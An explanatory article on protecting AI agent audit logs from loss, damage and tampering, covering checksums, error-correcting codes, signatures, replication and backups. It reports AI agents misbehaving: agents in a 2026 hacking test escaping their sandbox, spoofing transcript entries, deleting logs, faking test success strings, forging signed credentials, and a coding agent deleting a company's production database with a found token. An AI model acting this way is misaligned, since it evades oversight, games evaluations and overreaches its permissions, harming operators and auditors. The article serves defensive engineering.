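# Keeping AI Audit Logs Intact: Copies, Checksums, Error Correction and Control over Deletion

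## What is an AI audit log, and how can it fail?

An audit log is a time-ordered record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions, kept so that others can check them later. Each item in the log is called an entry. An AI audit log records what people asked an AI system and what it produced. If the system works as an agent, meaning an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands or calling other software, the log also records those actions. The log matters most when something has gone wrong, or when a customer or regulator wants to know what happened to some data. At that point it must be complete, with every entry unchanged since the software wrote it.

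In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an automated attacker inside part of its production systems. The attacker turned out to be a large group of agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could hack. The agents had escaped the test's isolated environment and were looking for ways to cheat on the test.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about a logging tool for agents, quotes the usual short account of the incident from the tool's author, Brian Kuan, who says that the agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days and that Hugging Face could retrieve only some of its logs. Both claims are broadly right, but Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives about 17,600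 as the number of actions "that we were able to recover", so the true total may be higher. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, which is four and a half days spread over five dates. A companion page, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, replays them one by one and gives the exact count as 17,613.

The agents had taken over a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that belonged to an unrelated third party, and they used it as their base. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them against its own platform's logs. Its first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), had described more than 17,000 events as the "full attacker action log". Eleven days later, Hugging Face described the logs as "some" rather than "full", and the later wording is the one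 to trust.

OpenAI held a second set of records, which were transcripts of each agent's reasoning and actions during its run. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 of these transcripts. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face describes one agent, but METR counted about 700 that joined the attack.

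The two companies' accounts also give different times for at least one event. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face has commands running with full administrator rights on the outside sandbox from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident puts the first code execution there at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. Resolving the difference requires checking the underlying log entries.

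### The path of one entry

Suppose that a user asks a coding agent to free some disk space. The agent proposes to delete a folder of temporary files, the user agrees, and the software records the step. The entry, invented here for illustration, might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Request | "Free up disk space on the build server", from user M. Okafor |
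| Command run | `rm -r /srv/build/cache` |
| Result | Finished without error after 2.3 seconds |
| Approval | M. Okafor, 09:13:58 UTC |

Real log formats vary. Kuan's tool, halo-record, writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. A tool call is a model's request to use outside software, such as the delete command above. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool call by a longer set of properties: the chain of people and agents who authorized it, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope of the permission, the time and session, and evidence of where the content behind the call came from. That last property is easy to leave out but can matter a good deal. An agent may delete a folder because its user asked, or because a web page it had just read contained a hidden instruction to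 do so, and the five fields above would look much the same in both cases.

The entry starts with the model, which only produces text, in this case a structured request that names the delete command and the folder. The harness, the program that runs the agent, reads the request, seeks approval if the rules require it, runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next step. The harness usually writes the log entry too. The approver is not always a person. In the "auto-review" mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and either refers the call to the user or blocks it. An approval field that holds only "yes" would not show whether a person or a model gave the approval.

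The finished entry then waits in a buffer, a piece of temporary memory, because writing every entry to disk immediately would slow the system down. From the buffer it goes to storage, which may be a file on the same machine or a log server elsewhere. An auditor, such as a customer, an insurer, a regulator or an investigator, then reads the stored log, possibly months later. The auditor was not there when the command ran, and so has to trust that the harness described the deleted folder correctly and that nothing has happened to the description since.

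### Four failures

An entry can fail that reader in four ways:

- Loss: the entry existed and is gone. The build server loses power while the entry is still in the buffer.
- Accidental damage: the entry is there, but a fault has changed its content. A failing disk flips a single bit and 09:14 becomes 09:54. (In the standard character code, "1" and "5" differ by one bit.)
- Deliberate alteration or deletion: someone changes or removes the entry after the harness wrote it. An administrator adds an approval that nobody gave.
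- False or missing from the start: the entry was wrong when the harness wrote it, or the harness never wrote one. The log shows a harmless command while a different one ran.

The distinction matters because the failures need different remedies. A second copy of the log can restore a lost entry, but it will contain the same false entries as the original. A checksum can reveal that the log was altered, but not that an action was never recorded.

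OpenAI's transcripts of the July attack had some of these failures, though the loss was modest. METR found that most of the transcripts were missing small stretches of activity, partly because the agents' containers (the sealed-off software environments in which they worked) had reset, and that an unknown share of the transcripts ended early. METR estimated that the surviving transcripts covered a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board they used to coordinate.

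At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that were false when they were recorded. The agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique. But 96 is probably too low, because METR had to search with AI classifiers, which missed some cases it later found by other means. Some agents also wanted to erase older parts of their transcripts. METR saw no attempt succeed but could not rule out that one had.

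OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI means only later edits or its graders and monitors read from some other log. METR's finding deserves more weight on this point because it is more specific. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

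### Noticing a change and preventing one

A log is tamper-evident if a check can reveal that someone changed it, much as a broken wax seal shows that an envelope has been opened. It is tamper-resistant if it is hard to change at all, like papers locked in a safe. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

Halo-record is tamper-evident. Each line includes a fingerprint of the line before it, so if someone edits an old line, the fingerprints from there on stop matching. Anyone can run this check without a key or an account. But the tool doesn't prevent edits, and the check can't detect them if the operator recomputes the fingerprints. Help Net Security explains that the file's owner can delete one embarrassing day, seal the chain again, and end up with a consistent log. Tamper resistance is independent of tamper evidence and comes from other measures, such as keeping the log on a machine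 that the agent cannot reach or limiting who may delete entries.

Fingerprints come in several kinds. They differ in who can compute them, and that decides what a match proves.

| Fingerprint | Who can compute it | What a match proves |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Anyone | An accidental change is unlikely |
| Cryptographic hash | Anyone | The data is the same data from which the fingerprint came |
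| Message authentication code (MAC) | Anyone who holds the secret key | A holder of the key made the fingerprint for exactly this data |
| Digital signature | The holder of the private key; anyone with the public key can check it | The private key signed exactly this data |

A checksum is a short value computed from data to detect accidental changes. The simplest kind adds up the numeric codes of all the characters and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. It would catch a change from 09:14 to 09:54 but miss a change from 09:14 to 09:41, because reordering the digits doesn't change the sum. Better checksums catch both. No checksum of this kind protects against deliberate tampering, because it is easy to craft a false entry with the same checksum as the true one.

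A cryptographic hash can close that gap, but only if a trustworthy copy of the hash is kept where a forger cannot replace it. The hash function *H* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint (256 bits for the common SHA-256), and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs *m* and *m′* with *H*(*m*) = *H*(*m′*). A forger therefore cannot make a false entry match the old hash. But *H* is public, so someone who can overwrite both the entry and the stored hash can compute a new hash that matches the false entry.

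A MAC adds a secret key *k*, so the fingerprint becomes *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*). An intruder without *k* cannot produce the right *t* for an altered entry, and the auditor checks an entry by recomputing *t* and comparing. But the auditor needs *k* to do this, and anyone who has *k* can also forge entries, so a MAC cannot settle a dispute between the two parties who share the key. A MAC also protects the log only as long as the key stays secret. The test that OpenAI's agents were taking used a MAC to generate the strings that each agent had to capture to prove a successful hack. METR reports that within hours the agents had worked out how the test produced the strings and could compute the right one for any task without hacking anything.

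A digital signature uses two keys. The operator signs an entry with a private key, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*). The auditor can therefore check the log without being able to forge it, and can show the signature to a court or a customer who trusts neither the operator nor the auditor. A valid signature establishes that the private key signed the entry, but not who used the key. According to noze, during the July intrusion the agents found one of Hugging Face's signing keys among the stored secrets of a server cluster, and from then on they issued their own access passes with valid signatures.

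A hash, a MAC or a signature fits a false entry as well as a true one.

### What is different about agents

Most of this applies to any computer system's log, but agents add difficulties of their own, starting with the amount of material. Of the 17,613 recovered actions, 7,677 fell on a single day. Reading the whole set at one action a minute, without sleep, would take a person twelve days. OpenAI's transcripts were longer still, often many millions of tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). They recorded when each run started and ended but not when each action happened, so METR had to reconstruct those times.

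AI models increasingly read these logs, but even an intact log is less useful if nobody can read it reliably. Hugging Face used models to rebuild the timeline in hours rather than days. METR spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, and reported that its analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that overlooked a large amount of data. METR could not rule out that the model reading the logs, GPT-5.6 Sol, had misled it on purpose, because that model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack.

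Agent logs also contain a lot of information that should not be shared. A prompt may contain medical details or a company's plans, and a command may contain a password. Hugging Face analysed its logs with a model on its own machines, partly because the logs referred to live credentials and partly because commercial models had refused the job, since a log of attack commands looks like an attack. Halo-record stores a hash and a redacted summary in place of a tool call's raw arguments. An auditor can then confirm that a given argument was the one used, but cannot read it from the log. The redaction matches common formats of secrets and personal data, so it would probably miss a disguised secret. In the July logs, where the agents had encoded much of their traffic, a plain search found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually found.

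Unlike a bank clerk, who normally can't write to the bank's audit log, an AI agent with broad rights on a machine often has write access to any log stored there, and it may have a reason to use it. At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record. The reasoning METR read was about fooling the test's automated scorer, and OpenAI likewise found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation by Swarm traces based on public evidence, also reports that the agents tried to remove traces of their work.

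Several agents noticed that they could edit or delete the log files inside their own containers. They correctly concluded that OpenAI's systems kept the real transcripts elsewhere, but a few deleted files anyway, in case it helped. The real transcripts appear to have stayed out of the agents' reach until 13 July, when METR's evidence ends. By 19 July, agents had broken out of a container on OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator rights over a cluster of its servers. METR had no transcripts from those days.

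## How do checksums and error-correcting codes catch and repair accidental damage?

The failing disk in the earlier example flipped one bit and turned 09:14 into 09:54. A computer can detect such a change by using a few extra bits stored with the entry, and can repair it with a few more. Both methods assume that the damage is accidental and that the entry was correct when the computer calculated the extra bits.

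### Cyclic redundancy checks

The usual checksum for detecting accidental damage is the cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. It treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number called the generator, and keeps the remainder. The division ignores carries, so each subtraction is an exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

Take the minutes "14" from the log entry. The last four bits of a digit's character code hold its value, so "14" shortens to 0001 0100. With the generator 10011 the remainder has four bits, and the computer first appends four zeros to make room for it. It then lines the generator up under the leading 1, applies XOR, and repeats until fewer than five bits remain:

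```
101000000
10011
  1110000
  10011
   111100
   10011
    11010
    10011
     1001
```

The remainder, 1001, is the checksum. Anyone who reads the entry later repeats the division and compares the new remainder with 1001. The damaged minutes "54" give 1110 and the swapped digits "41" give 0100, so this CRC catches both changes, including the swap that a simple sum misses.

An error can be written as a pattern with a 1 wherever a bit flipped and a 0 everywhere else. The damage changes the remainder by the remainder of this pattern, so a CRC misses an error only if the pattern is a multiple of the generator. A single 1 followed by zeros is never a multiple of a generator that contains two or more 1s, so a CRC with such a generator catches any single-bit error. With a standard generator, a CRC of *r* bits also catches any damage confined to a stretch of *r* bits. The common 32-bit CRC therefore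 always catches a swap of two neighbouring characters, which take up 16 bits. Longer random damage gets past a CRC in about one in 2^*r* cases, which is one in 16 for the toy version above and one in 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

Like any checksum, a CRC does not protect against deliberate changes. Someone who changes 14 to 54 can run the same division and store 1110 as the new checksum. Even a forger who cannot change the stored checksum can get around it. The calculation is so regular that, for a 32-bit CRC, the forger can always find four bytes that restore the old checksum when added to a free-text field.

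### The Hamming code

A CRC shows that something changed but not which bit to change back. In 1950 Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a code that also locates the error.

The Hamming (7,4) code stores four data bits in seven. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold parity bits, and the data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each parity bit makes the number of 1s in its group even. The groups come from writing each position in binary: position 5 is 101, or 4 + 1, so it belongs to the groups of parity bits 4 and 1. For the data 1011:

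| Parity bit | Positions in its group | Data bits in the group | Parity value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

Reading positions 1 to 7 in order gives 0110011.

If bit 5 flips, the memory holds 0110111. On the next read, the hardware counts the 1s in each group again and notes a 1 for an odd count and a 0 for an even one. Group 4 has three 1s, group 2 has four and group 1 has three. In that order the results are 101, which is binary for 5, so the hardware flips bit 5 back and recovers 1011. The method also corrects a flipped parity bit, which changes the count only in its own group.

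This code can't correct two flipped bits. If bits 5 and 6 both flip, the memory holds 0110101 and the three checks give 011, which is binary for 3. The hardware then flips bit 3, which was correct, and returns the data 0101. All the checks now pass, even though three of the four data bits are wrong.

One more parity bit, covering the whole word, lets the hardware distinguish two flipped bits from one. A single flip makes the total number of 1s odd. Two flips leave it even, but the group checks still fail, so the hardware can tell that there are two errors. It cannot repair them, but it can report the word as damaged instead of returning a wrong one. Three flips make the total odd again, so they look like a single flip.

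### What an error-correcting buffer repairs

An error-correcting buffer adds check bits to log entries while they wait in memory. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, seven for a Hamming code and one for overall parity. If a cosmic ray or leaking charge flips a bit, the hardware corrects it on the next read. A 200-byte entry fills 25 64-bit words, so it could survive 25 flips if each fell in a different word, but two flips in the same word would leave part of the entry unreadable. A power failure erases both the entry and its check bits.

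The hardware computes check bits for whatever value the processor sends. If the harness writes an approval that nobody gave, the check bits will match the false approval, and every later check will pass.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, point out that check bits also miss a processor's mistake if it happens before they are computed, because they then match the wrong value. They describe two cases from Alibaba's cloud service that could easily happen to a log. In one, part of a program put data and a checksum into a buffer it shared with another part. Because of a fault in the processor's cache, the second part sometimes read a version in which the data and checksum didn't match. In the other, the processor occasionally miscalculated the checksum itself, and a storage program kept reporting damaged data until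 engineers found the cause weeks later. A failed check is therefore a reason to recheck the entry, perhaps on another machine, before discarding it.

ECC memory also misses stray writes, in which a buggy program writes to an address that belongs to something else, because the memory generates matching check bits for every write. Codeword protection can detect stray writes in software. *Detection and Recovery Techniques for Database Corruption* (Bohannon, Rastogi and colleagues, 2003) describes a scheme that divides memory into regions and keeps a short codeword for each. Programs must make their changes through a set procedure, which also updates the codeword. A stray write bypasses this procedure, so the region no longer matches its codeword.

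The procedure updates the codeword without rereading the whole region. It calculates the change's effect, Δ, from the location and the old and new values, then combines Δ with the old codeword: *C*_new = *C*_old ⊕ Δ. If ⊕ is XOR, a region that holds 0110, 1100 and 0011 has the codeword 1001. A proper update of the second value to 1010 gives Δ = 1100 ⊕ 1010 = 0110 and a new codeword of 1111, which is the XOR of the three current values. If a stray write then changes 0011 to 0111, the values combine to 1011, which does not match the stored codeword, 1111.

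Bohannon and colleagues tested codeword checks on Dalí, an in-memory database. Checking the codeword at every read kept programs from using corrupted data, but it cut the number of transactions per second by 12% to 72%, and the settings that slowed the database less needed more memory for codewords. Checking in the background reduced throughput by 6% to 8%, but a program could read bad data before the next check. Checking at every read is probably practical for a log buffer, because the software normally reads each entry only once, when moving it to storage. Neither method detects a wrong value that a program writes through the proper procedure.

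### How often hardware corrupts data without reporting it

Engineers call damage that the hardware does not report silent corruption. The best-known field study of it on disks, *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008), covers 1.53 million drives in NetApp storage systems over 41 months, starting in January 2004. The systems kept a checksum for each 4-kilobyte block, verified it at every read, and reported failures to NetApp if the customer had switched reporting on.

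The study counted about 400,000 blocks that failed the check, but they came from only 3,855 drives. Of the cheaper "nearline" drives, 0.86% had at least one bad block, compared with 0.065% of the enterprise drives. Half of the affected drives had three bad blocks or fewer, but the worst had 33,000, and 1% of the affected drives produced more than half of all the failures. Most logs stored on such drives would therefore be undamaged, but a log on one of the worst drives could lose a lot of data.

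*Keeping Bits Safe* (Rosenthal, 2010) describes a test at CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which a program wrote large files to the laboratory's various storage systems over six months and checked whether they came back unchanged. Of roughly 97 petabytes written, about 192 megabytes came back wrong, an average of about two bytes per gigabyte. Two-thirds of that damage was permanent.

Both studies are old, and more recent work has examined processors. Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at Alibaba over 32 months and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 silently corrupted data. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of about 10 in 10,000 at Google, ranging from about 3 to 19 across 11 hardware platforms. The paper treats the platform figures as lower bounds because tests miss some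 faults.

Such a processor gives wrong outputs only occasionally. In Google's tests of known faulty processors, the median rate works out to about one wrong output per 1,200 hours of checking. The rate depends heavily on the task and sometimes on the temperature. One of Alibaba's processors failed a certain test only above 59 °C, which is within its normal range.

The two companies report very different results from early testing. Alibaba found 90% of its faulty processors before they went into service. For one widely used Google platform, a few days of testing before use found only 12% of the defective machines. But Alibaba counted only processors that failed its tests, whereas Google also counted machines it identified from crashes and other suspicious events (49%) or from checks inside its software (10%). Google's count also includes chips that crash without corrupting anything. Even so,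 it is probably the better guide to how many defects get past early tests, because Google did not rely on tests alone to find the defects that early testing missed.

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a fault of this kind that led to missing rows in a database. According to Wang and colleagues, the faulty machine sometimes miscalculated a file's size as zero. Meta's systems compress files that nobody is reading and decompress them on request. Operators often compress old logs too, so a similar fault could drop entries without an error message.

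The graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models can also make silent errors. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The silent errors arose in the computing circuits and did not correlate with the number of errors that ECC memory reported. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after it. If such a GPU runs an agent's model, it can change the model's output, and the log will accurately record the corrupted output.

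### Scrubbing

Scrubbing means rereading all stored data on a schedule and repairing whatever fails its check. It matters for audit logs because an old log may go unopened for years, and damage can be repaired only while an undamaged copy or enough redundant data remains.

NetApp's systems arrange disks in groups, a design called RAID. In the simplest version, one block in each set is a parity block that holds the XOR of the others, so the system can rebuild any one missing block from the rest. The same idea extends to coded fragments on separate machines. Parity alone does not show which block is damaged. It also misses two flipped bits at the same position in different blocks, because they cancel out (Sharuvan and Abdul Hadee, 2025, *Using Data Redundancy Techniques to Detect and Correct Errors in Logical Data*). A checksum for each block lets the system identify a single damaged block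 and rebuild it from the rest.

The NetApp systems scrubbed each group about once every two weeks. Scrubs found 49% of the bad blocks on nearline drives and 73% of those on enterprise drives. The systems found about 8% of the bad blocks only while rebuilding a failed disk. Single parity can't repair a bad block at that point, because it can replace only one missing block in a set and the failed disk already leaves one missing.

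NetApp's RAID software did find this 8% of the corruptions, but late enough to put data at risk. The figure seems to be the source of a popular claim that the RAID controller missed some 30,000 corruptions. Rosenthal writes that more than 30,000 went undetected until RAID restoration, which fits 8% of 400,000, but later retellings left out that they were eventually detected.

Scrubbing can also make a loss permanent. Sometimes a drive reports that it has written a block when it has not, so the old block stays in place with its old, matching checksum, but the parity already reflects the new block. When a scrub finds that the parity does not match the data blocks but every checksum is valid, NetApp's single-parity systems recalculate the parity from the data blocks, because they cannot tell which side is wrong. If the missing block held new log entries, this would erase the last information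 the system could have used to rebuild them. A scrubber for audit logs should therefore record each repair and keep the old parity until someone has compared the block with another copy.

### Where to compute and keep the checksum

A checksum can detect only changes that happen after it is computed. If a log server computes it when an entry arrives, an entry that changed on the way gets a valid checksum for the wrong content. The harness should therefore compute the checksum as soon as it creates the entry, and each later stage should verify and pass on that checksum without replacing it. If the server finds a mismatch while the entry is still in the harness's buffer, the harness can resend the entry. The server's check also runs on a different processor, which helps if the harness's processor is faulty. Wang and colleagues warn that CRC calculations rely heavily on vector instructions, which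 process several values at once and are among the processor features most prone to silent errors.

Storing the checksum away from the data helps detect the unwritten block described above. A checksum stored next to the block is as out of date as the block, so the two still match. The file system ZFS stores each block's checksum with the pointer to that block, so an old block fails the check against the new checksum. NetApp's systems instead used a label in each block that gives its file and position, and caught these errors when a program read the file. They found this error on 365 drives. One drive model in the NetApp study sometimes confirmed that it had saved data that were still in its temporary memory, and a power loss then erased them. The labels and parity made it possible to recover the data.

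Damage also tends to cluster. On nearline drives with two to ten bad blocks, more than half of the bad blocks were right next to another one. Bairavasundaram and colleagues therefore recommend storing redundant information far from the data and writing it at a different time. A different disk in the same cabinet may not be far enough. In one system, 92 disks developed bad blocks, probably because they shared a faulty part.

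## How do shadow copies, redundant controllers and fragments prevent loss?

Check bits can repair a few flipped bits, but to recover a log after its disk fails or someone deletes its folder, the operator needs the same entries stored somewhere else. A shadow copy is a second copy of a log, kept alongside the first or taken as a snapshot of it. Its protection depends largely on how soon it repeats changes made to the original.

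### Mirrors, delayed copies and snapshots

A live mirror repeats every change as it happens. With a synchronous mirror, the logging software waits until both copies hold an entry before it confirms the write, so the failure of one disk loses no confirmed entry. An asynchronous mirror copies each entry moments later and can lose entries still in transit. Both kinds also repeat deletions, so if an agent deletes the log folder, the mirror deletes its copy too.

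A delayed copy applies the same changes after a fixed wait, say six hours. Anyone who notices the 09:14 deletion before 15:14 can stop the copy from repeating it. If the copy receives new entries immediately but delays applying them, an engineer can then replay the waiting changes up to the deletion and lose almost nothing. If the entries stay on the original machine until the six hours are up, the last six hours of the log are lost with the original.

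A snapshot preserves the log as it stood at one moment. Later deletions from the log do not affect the snapshot, but it lacks everything written after it was taken. Daily snapshots can leave almost a full day of entries unprotected. On the busiest day of the July attack on Hugging Face, that would have been up to 7,677 actions.

| Copy | Does a mistaken deletion spread to it? | Recent entries it can lose |
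|---|---|---|
| Synchronous mirror | Yes, at once | None that the software had confirmed |
| Asynchronous mirror | Yes, within moments | Those in transit |
| Delayed copy | Yes, after the delay, unless someone stops it | Almost none if it receives entries at once, otherwise up to the full delay |
| Snapshot | No, unless the command also deletes snapshots | Everything since the last snapshot |

Many systems make snapshots by copy-on-write. The snapshot keeps pointing to the old blocks on the disk, and the system writes later changes to new blocks. This saves space, but the snapshot and the live log share every block that has not changed, so damage to a shared block affects both. Until someone copies such a snapshot to another disk, it protects against mistaken commands but not against failing hardware.

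Some databases take a snapshot just before a dangerous command. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open-weight models routine tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems. One of these, Apache Cassandra, takes a snapshot by default before anyone drops or empties a table. In the main runs, agents destroyed protected rows there in 83 trials, and the snapshots undid the damage in 82 of them. In the remaining trial, an update overwrote values in place, which does not trigger a snapshot. Another system, ClickHouse, keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, which helps only if someone notices quickly.

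Snapshots also expire. The hosting company Railway offers daily snapshots that it keeps for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its *Backups*. A customer who has only daily snapshots and discovers a deletion on the eighth day can no longer restore the data from them. In its *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number of them, because an attacker could otherwise push out the good backups by quickly making a series of corrupted ones.

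Blum and Beyer (2018), in *Achieving Digital Permanence*, match types of failure to remedies. They recommend a remote mirror against the loss of a whole site, and snapshots against slow damage to a small part of the data. They recommend replaying a saved list of changes after sudden, widespread damage by a malicious or ignorant person, and do not list a mirror as a remedy for that case.

### Redundant controllers

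A copy of the stored log doesn't help if the recording machine has stopped. Redundant controllers are two or more components that can each record or store entries, so no entries are lost if one fails.

In the simplest arrangement, an active controller records entries and passes them to a standby, which takes over if messages from the active one stop. A crash of the active controller would stop the messages, but so would a failure of the cable between the two. If the cable failed and the standby takes over, both controllers record entries, each with its own entry number 25, and the log splits in two.

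A majority prevents the split. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describes a method from the 1980s that survives the failure of *f* controllers with a group of 2*f* + 1, which is three controllers for one failure. Applied to a log, it works like this:

1. The harness sends an entry to the active controller, called the primary.
2. The primary gives the entry the next number and sends it to the others.
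3. Each of the others adds the entry once it holds all earlier ones, and replies.
4. After *f* replies, *f* + 1 controllers hold the entry, including the primary, and the primary confirms it to the harness.

If the primary stops responding, another controller replaces it, but only after the group has collected the logs of at least *f* + 1 members. Any two sets of *f* + 1 controllers out of 2*f* + 1 overlap, so every confirmed entry is in at least one of the collected logs. A primary that has lost contact with the others cannot gather *f* replies, so it cannot confirm entries. An unconfirmed entry may still be lost, and the new primary may give its number to a different entry. The harness should therefore keep each entry until it receives confirmation.

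Parallel recording does not need this coordination. The harness sends every entry to two or more controllers, which record separately, and the log survives as long as one of them works. However, the logs can have different gaps and list the entries in a different order, so an auditor can merge them easily only if the harness numbers the entries before sending them.

Voting can also handle a controller that stores the wrong content. Every controller records the log, and the reader accepts the version that most of them hold.

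### How many copies are enough?

If up to *f* stored copies may be wrong and the reader has nothing else to compare them with, 2*f* + 1 copies are enough, because at least *f* + 1 of them, a majority, will be correct. With only 2*f* copies, half could be wrong, leaving no majority.

If the reader also has a trusted fingerprint of the log, *f* + 1 copies are enough, because at least one is correct and the fingerprint shows which. Two copies and a fingerprint can therefore replace three copies, and the fingerprint, a 32-byte hash, is much easier to protect than a third copy of the log. The National Research Council's *Record Integrity and Authenticity* (2005), written for the US National Archives, recommends keeping several separate copies and a separately protected hash.

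Controllers that must agree on new entries face a harder problem, because messages between them can arrive late. Liskov's 2*f* + 1 is enough if faulty controllers simply stop. If they can also send false messages, because of a bug or because an intruder controls them, the minimum rises to 3*f* + 1. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, give the reason. Let the group have *n* controllers. Since *f* of them may never answer, the group must be able to proceed after *n* − *f* replies. But the missing controllers may be honest and merely slow, in which case *f* of the replies received may be false. That leaves *n* − 2*f* honest replies, and these must outnumber the false ones:

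*n* − 2*f* > *f*, so *n* > 3*f*.

The group needs at least four controllers to tolerate one faulty one. With three, it would have to act on two replies, and if one reply gives entry 25 as an approval and the other as a refusal, the group cannot tell which is correct.

| Task | Number needed | For one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Find the correct copy by majority | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Find the correct copy with a trusted fingerprint | *f* + 1 | 2 |
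| Agree on new entries when faulty controllers only stop | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Agree on new entries when faulty controllers may send false messages | 3*f* + 1 | 4 |

The last figure applies to networks such as the Internet, where there is no known limit on how late a message can be. Stricter timing guarantees can lower it. The harness can accept a confirmation once *f* + 1 of the four controllers have sent the same one, since at least one of those must be honest. The extra messages need not slow a system down much. Castro and Liskov built a file server this way, and in their benchmark it ran 3% slower than a standard one.

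The method does not stop the harness from sending a false entry. It also does not keep the data secret, because a faulty controller can leak what it stores. Each additional full copy of a log that contains prompts and passwords is another place they could leak from.

### Fragments

Full copies take up a lot of space, but a Reed–Solomon code needs less. It turns a log into *n* fragments, any *k* of which are enough to rebuild the log.

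Fragments can restore lost data because two points determine a straight line. To store the numbers 9 and 14 from the time 09:14, a system can place them at positions 1 and 2 and draw the line through them. The line rises by 5 at each step, so it passes through 19 at position 3 and 24 at position 4. The system then stores 9, 14, 19 and 24 on four different machines. If the first two machines fail, it can use the line through 19 and 24 to recover 9 and 14. Any two of the four numbers are enough to do this.

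With ten data values, the line becomes a polynomial curve of degree at most 9, which any ten of its points determine. A 10-of-14 code divides the log into ten fragments and computes four more from such curves, so the log survives the loss of any four of the 14 fragments. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which every result fits in one byte, so all the fragments are the same size.

Suppose that each storage location has a 1% chance of losing its contents before anyone replaces them, and that the locations fail independently. Three full copies all fail with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, and take up three times the space of the log. The 10-of-14 code takes up only 1.4 times the space. It fails when five or more fragments are missing:

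P(failure) = Σ C(14, *i*) × 0.01^*i* × 0.99^(14 − *i*), for *i* = 5 to 14

Here C(14, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* fragments out of 14. The chance that exactly five fragments are missing is 2,002 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁹, or about 1.83 in ten million, and the remaining cases bring the total to about 1.9 in ten million. The code is about five times less likely to lose the log than three copies, and it uses less than half the storage.

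This advantage holds only while the loss rate is below about 2.5% per location. Above that, three copies are safer, and at 10% the code fails about nine times as often as they do. Repairs also require more reading, since the system must read ten fragments to rebuild one. The code can replace four missing fragments but can correct only two wrong ones if their positions are unknown. As with parity blocks, a checksum on each fragment identifies the wrong ones when the damage is accidental.

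### When all the copies fail together

These probabilities assume that one failure does not make another more likely. On 24 April 2026, a single command deleted both the production database and its backups at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a mismatched credential during a routine task in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token allowed any operation, including deletion. Railway's interface required no confirmation. Nine seconds later the volume was gone, along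 with the production database and the volume-level backups stored on it. The newest backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

Crane restored that backup and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that it came back "apparently in full".

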